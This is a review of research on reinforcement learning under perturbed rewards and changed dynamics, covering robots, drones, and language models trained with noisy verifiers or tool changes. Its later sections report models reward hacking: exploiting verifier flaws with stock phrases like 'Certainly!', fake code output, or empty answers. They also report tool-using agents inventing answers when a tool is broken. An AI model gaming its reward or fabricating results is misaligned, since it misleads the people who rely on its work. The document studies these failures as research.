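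The claim that training on perturbed rewards does not prepare an agent for a changed environment is therefore an inference from the theory and from the failures of agents trained with ordinary rewards.

There is strong reason to think that correcting perturbed rewards does not prepare an agent for a changed environment. Even a perfect correction only matches training on true rewards, and agents trained on true rewards lost badly at altered versions of Pong and Boxing. The case is weaker for added reward noise, because noise changes which situations the agent encounters during training. If Bono and colleagues are right that the range of situations covered in training determines how well a policy transfers, noise that leads an agent to try more situations could help it after some changes.

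*Robust Gymnasium* would allow a direct test. An experimenter could train one group of robots on correct rewards, one on noisy rewards, one on corrected noisy rewards, and one on correct rewards with added noise. All four groups would then walk with a longer torso or on a more slippery floor, and the experimenter would compare their true rewards. The environment module can alter the reward function as well as the dynamics, so the experimenter would have to keep the reward function fixed. The groups would also need similar scores before the change, because a robot that already walks badly has less reward to lose, like the novices at Pong.

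## What must training vary to prepare an agent for a changed environment?

To give a robot practice with skidding, a trainer has to change the effects of the robot's actions, but can leave the reward correct.

### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation trains an agent across many versions of a simulator with randomly drawn properties. If $\mu$ is one draw of properties, such as masses and friction, and $\rho$ is the distribution they come from, the agent maximises its average return over all the draws:

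$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\mu}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big]$$

The reward function $r$ is the same in every version.

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a policy to push a puck to a target with a simulated robot arm, then ran it on a real arm without further training. For each simulated attempt they randomised 95 properties, including the mass of each part of the arm (from a quarter to four times its normal value), the friction of the puck, the delay between actions and the noise in the observations. They used the same reward rule in every attempt, giving 0 if the puck was at the target and −1 if it wasn't.

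| Policy | Success in randomised simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No memory, trained without randomisation | 51% | 0% | 10 |
| No memory, trained with randomisation | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Sees the last eight states and actions, with randomisation | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Recurrent network, with randomisation | 91% | 89% | 28 |

There were few real trials, but chance is a poor explanation for the gap between the first two rows. We calculate that if those two policies were equally good, the second would get all eight successes only about once in 650 times.

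A recurrent network keeps a memory of what has happened so far. If the puck slides further than expected after the first push, the network can push more gently next time. A policy without memory has to use the same push for slippery and sticky pucks. When the researchers stuck a packet of crisps to the bottom of the real puck, which changed how it slid, the recurrent policy still succeeded 91% of the time.

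Peng and colleagues also trained recurrent policies, each with one property held fixed. Success on the real arm fell to 64% with fixed masses, 48% with fixed friction, 29% with a fixed delay between actions and 25% without observation noise. Varying physical properties such as mass and friction was therefore not enough, because the real arm also differed from the simulator in its timing and sensors.

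### How wide the range should be

In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the range on small racing drones. They fitted a simulator to flights of a real drone with 3-inch propellers, then trained controllers with each fitted value varied by up to 0%, 10%, 20% or 30%. They flew each controller three times for 12 seconds through a course of gates. They also trained a general controller on ranges wide enough to include a second drone with 5-inch propellers. The table shows results for the smaller drone.

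| Randomisation | Gates passed in simulation | Gates passed in real flight | Average reward in real flight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46 | 5–7 | 8.1 |
| 10% | 46 | 38–39 | 59.7 |
| 20% | 43 | 35–36 | 55.6 |
| 30% | 41 | 37 | 53.6 |
| General controller | 42 | 31 | 49.3 |

Without randomisation, the controller failed even on the drone whose measurements were used in its simulator. A little randomisation fixed most of the problem, but more of it made the drone slower, because a controller that has to suit many possible drones can't fly any of them at the limit. *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another small drone. Too little randomisation made that drone less accurate, mainly in height, while too much significantly degraded its control. The paper recommends varying mass, inertia, motor behaviour and thrust by 10% to 20%.

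Randomisation did not prepare controllers for values outside its range. In simulation, controllers specialised for one drone crashed on the other in at least 99.8% of flights, even when trained with 30% randomisation. The two drones' thrust values were 14.3 and 27.1. Randomisation could raise the lower value only to 18.6 and reduce the higher one only to 19.0, so neither controller had trained with the other drone's thrust. The general controller crashed in 5.4% of simulated flights on the smaller drone and 1.2% on the larger one.

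Ferede and colleagues were surprised to find no clear improvement when they gave the network a memory of its last few states or actions. This conflicts less with the puck experiment than it seems to, since a short history added almost nothing there either, and only the recurrent network did much better. Giving the network the drone's true properties also brought no clear improvement, though it should have helped. The researchers suggest that the network may have needed longer training to use them.

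Maximising an average also has a drawback of its own. Take the delivery robot whose ramp is worth $60p-50$ at a success rate of $p$, against 6 for the long route. Suppose the trainer draws $p$ evenly from the range 0.90 to 0.98 and the robot can't see how wet the ramp is. The average success rate is 0.94, so the ramp is worth 6.4 on average and the robot learns to use it every time, including on the wettest days, when it is worth only 4. (And varied training isn't always better even on average, as the games in which agents did best after training without the noise they later faced show.)

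### An adversary that pushes

Instead of drawing changes at random, a trainer can have a second agent look for the harmful ones. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, start from the observation that an error in a simulator acts like an extra force. More friction than expected, for example, is equivalent to a force at the point of contact that opposes the motion. Their method, RARL, adds an adversary $\nu$ that applies a force $b_t$ at each step while the agent takes its action $a_t$:

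$$\max_\pi\min_\nu\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\nu}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t,b_t)\Big]$$

The adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's reward. The agent trains for a while against a fixed adversary, then the adversary trains against a fixed agent, and the two keep alternating. Both have to keep learning, because an agent that always met the same adversary could learn to exploit that adversary's particular behaviour.

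This adversary moves the robot into situations it would not otherwise have reached, so the robot can practise recovering from them, whereas the imaginary adversary in policy regularisation could only relabel the rewards. On a simulated one-legged hopper, the adversary learned to counteract gravity while the foot was on the ground. This reduced friction, so the hopper was in effect training on a slippery floor, although nobody had programmed one.

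Pinto and colleagues trained agents at one mass and one friction, then tested them at others. For most combinations of the two, agents trained against an adversary kept more of their reward than ordinary agents did, though the paper shows the size of the advantage only in graphs. On an unchanged running robot, the best adversarially trained policy scored 5,444, against 5,093 for the best ordinary one. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) presents a later adversarial method that also did much better than the methods it was compared with on the hopper and the running robot when mass and friction changed together.

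These gains don't appear on every task. In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) tested several methods, all built on the same learning algorithm, on balancing a pole on a cart, and averaged the results of 20 training runs. The adversary could push with a force of up to 2.5, and the random masses covered all those used in the tests. The table shows average costs, where lower is better. CoDRA is their own method.

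| Training | No change | Constant sideways force of 6 | Worst combination of masses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Random masses | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| Random forces | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| CoDRA | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

Training with random masses protected agents best against changed masses and worst against a force. RARL performed almost the same as ordinary training under the force, which was more than twice as strong as any used in its training. Its training with forces didn't carry over to changed masses either. So the idea that forces can imitate any error in a simulator holds only for some bodies and tasks.

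The adversary's strength also needs a limit. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an adversary which can always knock the robot over teaches it nothing. CoDRA therefore has the adversary maximise a ratio instead of the cost alone:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t\gamma^t\|b_t\|^2\big]}$$

where $c_t$ is the agent's cost and $\|b_t\|$ the size of the force. Pushing harder pays off for the adversary only if the cost rises by a larger proportion than the squared force.

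This helped most on a harder task, balancing a pole with a second pole hinged on top, where an attempt ends when the poles fall. Under a constant force of 4, the poles fell in 8% of attempts with CoDRA, compared with at least 54% with the main alternatives. CoDRA also had the lowest penalty for eight of nine combinations of pole masses, although it had never trained with altered masses. But its average advantage over random forces across the mass combinations could have been due to chance, and in the ninth combination, a heavy upper pole on a light lower one, its penalty was 6.17, against 1.65 for the best method.

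Training a second learner also requires more experience. *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a comparison in which RARL still performed poorly against a worst-case adversary after 1,000 training episodes.

### Calculating the worst dynamics

A trainer whose simulator can't be altered can still calculate what altered dynamics would do. Distributionally robust training gives each state and action an uncertainty set $\mathcal P(s,a)$ of possible transition probabilities and optimises for the worst of them. Values then obey a robust Bellman equation:

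$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big]$$

The only difference from the ordinary equation for the best policy is the minimum over $p$.

For some sets this minimum is easy to calculate. Xu, Ganesh and Aggarwal (2025), in *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, consider, among others, a contamination set, in which an adversary may redirect a share $\delta$ of the probability anywhere it likes. It will choose the worst state, so the minimum is

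$$(1-\delta)\sum_{s'}T(s'|s,a)\,V(s')+\delta\min_x V(x)$$

An agent can estimate this from ordinary experience by combining the value of the state it reached with the lowest value in its table. Xu and colleagues prove that this kind of Q-learning comes within $\epsilon$ of the right answer after on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ samples. Their proof in effect assumes that the agent keeps returning to every state, so it does not cover the yard that the delivery robot never saw in training.

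The robot on the dry ledge shows how much depends on the choice of set. (The numbers are our own.) Let $\delta$ be 0.2 and let a fall be worth 0. If the set allows falls only on the ledge, the robot's estimate for the ledge drops from 0.90 to $0.9\times0.8^2=0.58$, the correct figure for a wet ledge, even though the robot has never fallen. It then takes the detour, worth 0.73. But if the set allows a fall at every step everywhere, the robot could fall at any of the detour's four steps, so the detour is worth only $0.73\times0.8^4=0.30$ and the robot goes back to the ledge. A trainer who prepares the robot for the worst case therefore still has to know roughly what might change and where.

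Most methods also let the adversary choose the worst probabilities separately for each state and action. A wet day makes the whole floor slippery to a similar degree, but separate choices ignore this link and allow combinations that no single day would produce. Lu, Sester and Zhang (2025) note in *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-learning* that problems with linked changes are NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves all of them efficiently.

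### DR-SAC

Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DR-SAC*, bring this approach to robots with continuous states and actions. They modify SAC, the algorithm with an entropy bonus, so that it plans for the worst dynamics within a limited KL divergence of the training dynamics $T$:

$$\mathcal P(s,a)=\big\{p:\;D(p\,\|\,T(\cdot|s,a))\le\delta\big\}$$

A standard result reduces the search for the worst $p$ to a search for a single number $\beta$:

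$$\max_{\beta\ge0}\Big\{-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}\big[e^{-V(s')/\beta}\big]-\beta\delta\Big\}$$

The exponential gives the most weight to next states with low values, which makes the result pessimistic. Solving for $\beta$ separately for every state and action took 260 minutes of training on a simple pendulum, versus 1.7 minutes for SAC. Cui and colleagues instead train a network to predict $\beta$, which cuts the time to 4.7 minutes.

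DR-SAC learns offline, from a fixed record of a million transitions in the unaltered environment. Since it can't retry actions in the environment, it trains a second network on the record to generate plausible next states. Unlike domain randomisation and RARL, it therefore doesn't need an adjustable simulator.

On a lunar lander whose engines lost 20% of their power after training, DR-SAC scored 240 while every other method scored below 180. The paper's headline figure is that DR-SAC scored 9.8 times as much as SAC at a 30% loss, but the ratio is that large mostly because SAC's score had fallen close to zero. On the simulated running robot, when the damping of the back joints changed by up to 50%, DR-SAC scored above 6,300 and SAC somewhat below 5,950, a gain of about 6%. These gains add to the partial protection that SAC's entropy bonus already gives.

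The comparison probably makes DR-SAC look slightly better than it is. Cui and colleagues tried several values of $\delta$ for each task and kept the one that performed best, apparently judging by robustness to the changes used in the tests. A trainer who doesn't know what will change can't choose $\delta$ this way.

The KL set also can't include outcomes that had zero probability in training, because the KL divergence becomes infinite as soon as one of them is possible. By our calculation, a set that includes a 10% failure rate on the ramp needs a $\delta$ of 0.021 if the robot failed 5% of the time in training and 0.37 if it failed 0.1% of the time. If it never failed, no $\delta$ is large enough. DR-SAC would therefore not help a robot trained only on a dry ledge. The contamination set doesn't have this problem. Neither does the set used by Lu, Sester and Zhang, which is based on how far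 probability has to move between outcomes and can include any outcome the trainer lists as possible in advance.

### Minimax regret as an answer to excessive caution

An agent that prepares for the worst success rate between 0.90 and 0.98 values the ramp at 4 and the long route at 6, so it never uses the ramp. When the ramp is dry and worth 8.8, the agent gets 2.8 less per trip than it could have. Widening the range only gives the agent more reasons to avoid the ramp, without making it better at anything.

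Minimax-regret training penalises missed opportunities as well as failures. The regret in one version $\mu$ of the environment is the gap between the best possible return there and the agent's own, and the agent minimises the largest such gap:

$$\min_\pi\max_\mu\Big[\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\mu)-J(\pi,\mu)\Big]$$

where $J(\pi,\mu)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ in version $\mu$. If the robot uses the ramp on a share $q$ of its trips, its regret is $2q$ on the wettest day and $2.8(1-q)$ on the driest. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at $q=0.58$.

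| Objective | Trips over the ramp | Return, wettest day | Return, driest day | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best average | 100% | 4.0 | 8.8 | 2.0 |
| Best worst case | 0% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| Smallest largest regret | 58% | 4.8 | 7.6 | 1.2 |

The difference is clearest when the agent can earn nothing in some version of the environment. Suppose that on certain days the customer is away and every delivery earns 0. The worst case is then 0 whatever the robot does, so a worst-case objective ranks all routes equally. Regret on those days is also 0, because no route could have earned more, so an objective based on regret still depends on the days when the choice of route matters.

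The drawback of using regret is that the trainer has to know the best possible return in every version. In a complicated environment, the trainer can only estimate it, for instance by training a second agent in the same versions and comparing scores. If the second agent is weak too, the estimated regret will be too small in the versions that both agents find hard. Using regret also doesn't correct for a badly chosen range. If the range went down to a success rate of 0.5, the robot would use the ramp on only about 10% of its trips.

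### Combining varied dynamics with corrected rewards

In principle, a trainer can correct a noisy reward and vary the dynamics at the same time. If the trainer knows the sensor's error rates and they stay constant, the agent can use surrogate rewards in each version of a randomised simulator, or in the robust Bellman equation, without changing which policy is best.

None of the experiments described so far does this. The twice-regularised method of Derman and colleagues comes closest, since its penalty covers both uncertain rewards and uncertain dynamics. But it guards against the worst reward within a limit and doesn't try to recover the true one. The learners that tolerate corruption in both rewards and dynamics aim to do well in the original environment. Cui and colleagues keep the reward fixed and say the analysis for a perturbed reward is similar.

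The combination becomes difficult when the agent has to estimate the error rates itself. Suppose the delivery robot has a perfect sensor and trains on ramps with success rates between 0.90 and 0.98. About 94% of its crossings earn 10 and 6% earn −50. If the robot takes a majority vote over these rewards, it will treat 10 as the true reward and every −50 as a misreading. If it then applies the surrogate formula with an error rate of 6%, its corrected rewards for the ramp average 10 instead of 6.4, by our calculation. The correction removes the effect of the accidents that the trainer added to the simulator for the robot to learn from.

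A robot can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose its ramp used to fail 5% of the time, and it now observes a reward of −50 on 10% of its trips. The ramp may have become wet, in which case the robot should take the long route. Or the sensor may have started to misreport about 5.3% of successful crossings as accidents, in which case the ramp is still the better choice. Both explanations predict the same rewards, so the robot can't tell them apart from rewards alone, however many more trips it makes.

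The next state can often show whether a reward of −50 is genuine, because a robot that has tipped over is lying on its side. A reward critic that takes the next state into account, like that of Chen and colleagues, could learn that −50 is genuine when the robot is on its side and false when it is upright. A trainer could also measure the sensor's errors on crossings with known outcomes before varying the dynamics. This stops working when one change affects both the sensor and the dynamics, such as rain that wets the ramp and gets into the sensor.

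An adversary makes noisy rewards more dangerous. If it learns from the same faulty sensor as the agent, it is rewarded whenever the sensor reads low, whether or not the robot has failed. It may then learn to steer the robot to places where the sensor wrongly reads low, and the robot will practise avoiding those places instead of learning to stay upright.

Simulation avoids most of these problems because the simulator can compute the true reward exactly. The problems remain for agents that learn on real hardware or keep learning after deployment, and for tasks where even a simulator must rely on a fallible judge of the agent's success.

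## Do the same limits appear in language models trained on imperfect rewards?

Language models often learn from rewards that can be wrong. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a model answers a question, such as a maths problem, and a verifier marks the answer 1 for right or 0 for wrong. Some verifiers are programs that compare the final answer with an answer key or run the model's code against a set of tests, and others are language models.

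Many trainers use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers each question several times, and the algorithm compares the answers within the group. An answer with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{group average}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If two of eight answers are right, the group average is 0.25, so the right answers score 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below it. If all eight get the same mark, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

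A verifier makes a false positive when it accepts a wrong answer and a false negative when it rejects a right one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that programs that compare answers with a key mostly make false negatives. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, usually rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. Tests for code more often make false positives. Language models acting as judges also tend to make false positives, and some have accepted an answer that consisted of a single colon.

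### Why random errors mostly slow learning

Suppose the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability $e_{\text{FP}}$ and rejects a right one with probability $e_{\text{FN}}$, whatever the answer looks like. As with the faulty dust sensor, the errors on average multiply the reward gap between right and wrong answers by $1-e_{\text{FP}}-e_{\text{FN}}$ and add the constant $e_{\text{FP}}$ to every reward. The robot could collect more of this constant by prolonging an attempt, but a language model can't, because each answer gets one reward regardless of its length. Subtracting the group average also removes the constant.

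With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1. If half the group is right, the group average is 0.45, so right answers earn 0.35 more than the average, compared with 0.5 under accurate rewards. The training signal is 70% as strong but still favours right answers. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the signal's strength again but not its direction. If the two error rates add up to 1, no signal remains, and if they add up to more, training favours wrong answers.

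Some of the experiments that Gupta and Joshi collect fit this well. Ang Lv and colleagues reversed the marks on 40% of questions, and the model Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems. With correct marks it reached 75.85%. Rad and colleagues, who trained models to write code, found that learning slowed, stopped or reversed depending on the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates. The type of error also mattered. When the sum was 0.7, the model scored 16.0 if most errors were false negatives and 14.6 if most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for correct marks.

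Other results are worse than the formula suggests. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Ang Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the marks, although 40% of the signal should have remained. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. They trained for a fixed time and with a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving away from its original behaviour. Noise weakens the reward but not the penalty, so training can settle closer to where it began, and more training won't necessarily close the gap.

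### Two corrections for a noisy verifier

Cai, Wang and colleagues propose two ways to undo the errors in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Their backward correction replaces each observed reward $\tilde r$ with

$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-e_{\text{FP}}}{1-e_{\text{FP}}-e_{\text{FN}}}$$

This is the surrogate reward for levels 1 and 0.

The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. It gives every accepted answer the weight $e_{\text{FN}}$ and every rejected answer the weight $e_{\text{FN}}-1$. For a right answer, the average weight is

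$$(1-e_{\text{FN}})\,e_{\text{FN}}+e_{\text{FN}}\,(e_{\text{FN}}-1)=0$$

and for a wrong one it is $-(1-e_{\text{FP}}-e_{\text{FN}})$. On average, training leaves right answers alone and makes wrong ones less likely. Because probabilities have to add up to 1, this moves the model in the same direction as training on correct marks.

Both corrections only rescale and shift the verifier's scores, and ordinary GRPO cancels any rescaling or shift when it subtracts the group average and divides by the standard deviation. Feeding corrected rewards into GRPO would therefore produce practically the same updates as feeding in uncorrected ones. Cai and colleagues point this out and instead use their corrected values in place of the advantages, with a fixed scale.

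The backward correction then amounts to taking larger steps. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes it as effectively a change in the learning rate. The forward correction changes more than the step size. It does not compare answers within the group, so the model also learns from questions on which the verifier rejected every answer.

Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by sending a random 10% of rejected answers to TinyV, a small language model that checks them again. Suppose the main verifier accepts 400 of 1,024 answers, and about 62 of the 624 rejected answers go to TinyV. If TinyV overturns 10 of these rejections, there were probably about 100 false negatives among the 624, which gives a rate of 100/(100 + 400), or 20%. Each new estimate has a weight of one tenth in a running average, so the estimated rate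 can change as the model does. The method assumes that every answer the main verifier accepts is correct.

The table shows the average percentage of questions a model answers correctly in one attempt, across six sets of maths problems. The main verifier was a program with an answer key, and its errors occurred naturally.

| Model | Before training | Answer-key program | Language model as judge | Program, with some rejections overturned | Overturned rejections and forward correction |
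| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The correction raises the score by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the program alone, but the gains vary by task. The smallest Qwen model rose from 15.0 to 20.3 on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, but fell from 69.4 to 68.6 on MATH-500. When models get eight attempts at each question and need only one to succeed, the correction slightly lowers the average for two of the four.

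In another test, Cai and colleagues violated their assumption that error rates are constant. The verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of right ones, depending on the format. Training on the uncorrected marks lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score from 20.3 to 17.6. With the backward correction it scored 31.2, and with the forward correction 31.9.

This gap is puzzlingly large. The two error rates never add up to more than 65%, so uncorrected training should have improved the model slowly instead of making it worse. Part of the gap may come from the fixed scale, if the uncorrected runs used the ordinary GRPO formula. Training on uncorrected marks with the same fixed scale would show how much the correction itself contributes.

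### When errors depend on the answer

Subtracting the group average removes the effect of false positives only if every wrong answer is equally likely to be accepted by mistake. Suppose two of eight answers are right, but the verifier also accepts any answer that contains a certain word, and one wrong answer contains it. Three answers now get a reward of 1, the group average is 0.375, and training reinforces the wrong answer exactly as much as the right ones. As more answers include the word, the verifier makes more mistakes, until nearly every answer gets 1 and the training signal disappears.

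Egashira and colleagues built such verifiers for sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B got about 20% of the sums right before training and about 90% after training with an accurate verifier. Moderate random errors in the verifier delayed learning but had little effect on the final score.

In most cases, systematically rejecting right answers also only delayed learning. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that caused errors in the language detector.

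Systematically accepting wrong answers did more damage. In the figures Gupta and Joshi quote, accuracy reached 85.6% with an accurate verifier, stalled at 64.3% when the verifier accepted any answer containing "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when the word was "python". Models rewarded for "Certainly" opened with "Certainly!" and mostly went on to reason correctly, while those rewarded for "python" wrote something like computer code and made up its output.

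Egashira and colleagues trace the difference to how common a pattern is at the start of training and whether answers that contain it are better or worse than average. A common pattern that goes with wrong answers leads to collapse. A pattern that goes with right answers usually leads to a plateau, because the model gets the maximum reward before it has finished learning. A rare pattern that goes with wrong answers tends to disappear.

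A lower error rate doesn't guarantee a better result either. When Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that accepted any answer within a certain distance of the right one, training stalled. They then halved the range, so that the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. It now made fewer errors on any given set of answers, yet the models did worse, probably because they learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

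The household robot in the shower had the same problem, since it could return to the false reward at any time. Real judges have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe training a model with a language-model judge that approved stock phrases. After training, 94.26% of the model's answers consisted of "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

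Neither correction was designed for such errors. Cai and colleagues show that the remaining bias is a covariance between the verifier's errors and the features of an answer that training can make more common. This covariance is zero for random errors, but not when a judge gives higher scores to answers containing a certain phrase, and a correction based on average error rates can't remove it. Zhu and Kang replaced answer keys with a model's own wrong answers, and the forward correction failed even with the true error rates.

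Occasional access to an accurate verifier helps more. Egashira and colleagues found that with an accurate verifier at every tenth training step, most models that would have plateaued improved later instead. Preventing collapse required an accurate verifier at every second step. The models usually kept the habit they had been rewarded for but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### Random rewards that raise scores

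In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, even though random rewards have no connection with the answers. Gupta and Joshi recount that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that most of Qwen's gain disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

Shao and colleagues' explanation was clipping, the limit that GRPO puts on each update. They argued that clipping favours what the model already tends to do, which for this model includes reasoning in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this. According to Gupta and Joshi, it finds the effect of clipping too small to provide a signal and reports gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family.

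*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to contaminated tests instead. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.60% of them, compared with 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen had apparently seen many of the problems before. On a new set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The wrong prompt format also lowered Qwen's score before training, so some of the apparent learning may be the model getting used to the format. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), which analyses the network's internals, also links the gains to memorised answers.

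*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives a broader explanation, in which random rewards can strengthen useful behaviour that a model already produces in response to its input. It reports that training an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless text gave sharply different results depending on whether the text came with an instruction to solve a maths problem.

The studies use different models, prompts and settings, so the cause remains unsettled. Still, a higher score on an old test is poor evidence that a model has learned from its rewards. This concern applies to Cai and colleagues' results because two of their four models belong to the Qwen2.5-Math family. The 2025 AIME is a fairer test because it is newer than those models. The smaller model scored 5.6 on it when trained on the program's marks alone and 10.7 with the forward correction, while the larger model scored 13.5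 and 14.6.

### Agents whose tools change

While a language model works on a maths problem, its environment can hardly change, because the state is the text so far and each word the model writes is always added to it. An agent that uses tools also receives results from a database, a website or another program. If a tool starts to follow new rules, the transition dynamics change.

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, trained agents on a fixed set of 12 tools, then changed the tools. The tasks involved looking up places and phone numbers and calculating distances and ticket prices. One agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, learned with GRPO, and another learned by copying worked examples (supervised fine-tuning). The rewards were based on known answers, with a small part for correct formatting, so reward noise played no role.

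The GRPO agent handled new output formats, switched to another tool when an error message required it, and mostly followed new calculation rules. But its accuracy fell steeply when the tools had to run in the opposite order, with tool B's result needed before tool A could be used. The agent often acted as if the old order still applied, even though the new order was in the instructions.

The GRPO agent also failed when a necessary tool stopped working and no other could replace it. It often acknowledged that the tool was unavailable, then made up an answer anyway. Every training task had been solvable, so the agent had never earned a reward for declining to answer. The rewards on those tasks were already accurate, so correcting them wouldn't have helped.

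Lv and colleagues tested a remedy only on the agent that copied examples. They altered 30% of its examples by adding unexpected tool results, broken tools that called for a refusal, and reworded names and descriptions. The first three columns of the table show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the agent's accuracy with unaltered tools. The last column shows how often the agent correctly refused.

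| Training | Familiar tool name, use now forbidden | Tool replaced by another | Tool order reversed | Refusals when a tool is broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −29.8 | −8.5 | −8.5 | 12.2% |
| Unaltered examples | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| Unexpected results only | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7% |
| Broken tools only | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2% |
| Reworded tools only | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1% |
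| All three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

Training on unaltered examples made the agent more fragile than it had been before training. Each alteration mainly helped with the kind of change it resembled, much as random masses protected a simulated cart and pole against changed masses but not against a sideways force. Rewording was an exception because it also helped with the reversed order. The agent learned by copying examples, so these results don't show how much the same variety would help an agent that learns from rewards.

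*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trained agents on four kinds of household chore in the text game ALFWorld and tested them on two others. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded 58.1% of the time on one and 36.0% on the other, compared with 42.8% and 21.2% for a prompted model without training. Meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to adapt to new tasks, raised success rates by a further 23 and 14 points or so.

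The drop is larger when the whole environment is new. In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026), a small model trained with GRPO on ALFWorld completed 66.7% of tasks in unseen ALFWorld environments but 5.7% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Also training the model to predict the results of its actions raised these figures to 76.3% and 10.8%. In tests on familiar environments, most of the benefit vanished when the predictions were trained on shuffled or random results. The model evidently gained from accurate information about the environment's dynamics, and a reward of 1 or 0 contains little of that information.

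Training in one environment can also help or harm an agent in another. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) found gains in most cases. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on search questions gained 18.48 points on WebShop. But training a model of the same size on BabyAI, a simple grid world, cut its WebShop score from 28.59 to 10.25 because the model no longer used the shop's actions correctly.

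The gains suggest that language models have an advantage over the Atari agents, which began with no experience. Pretraining has already exposed a language model to text about shops, databases and error messages, and further training can strengthen skills that are useful in many places. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) trained a model in a single, detailed simulation of customer support. The model's success rate on Toolathlon, which has 108 tasks across 32 different applications, rose from 18.8% to 25.6%. One environment can evidently be enough for some transfer if its tasks are varied.

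### Noisy rewards and new conditions together

None of these experiments trains agents on noisy rewards and then alters their tools. Gupta and Joshi, who searched for studies up to September 2026, conclude that researchers have audited the verifiers for such agents but have not studied how those verifiers affect training. That is slightly too strong, because Sumyk and Kosovan trained desktop agents with a fallible judge, though they tested the agents on new tasks in the same operating systems.

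Cai and colleagues come closest to testing this. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on maths problems and then tested its general knowledge with school science questions. The model scored 73.9% both before training and after training on correct rewards. Training on noisy rewards reduced the score to 43.9% without correction, but gave 74.2% with the forward correction.

Noisy rewards can therefore hurt performance well beyond the training task, and correcting the noise can prevent this. The model trained with the correction did about as well as the one trained on correct marks, but not noticeably better, as the theory of surrogate rewards predicts. However, the experiment used a single small model and changed only the subject of the questions.

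The tools that Lv and colleagues built would allow a proper test, because every solvable task has a known answer. An experimenter could flip a fixed share of the marks, correct them for some agents but not others, and then reverse the order of the tools. If the agents kept learning after that change, the experimenter would also have to remeasure the verifier's errors, because a verifier that expects the old output format may reject right answers in the new one, and the correction would then use the wrong error rates.
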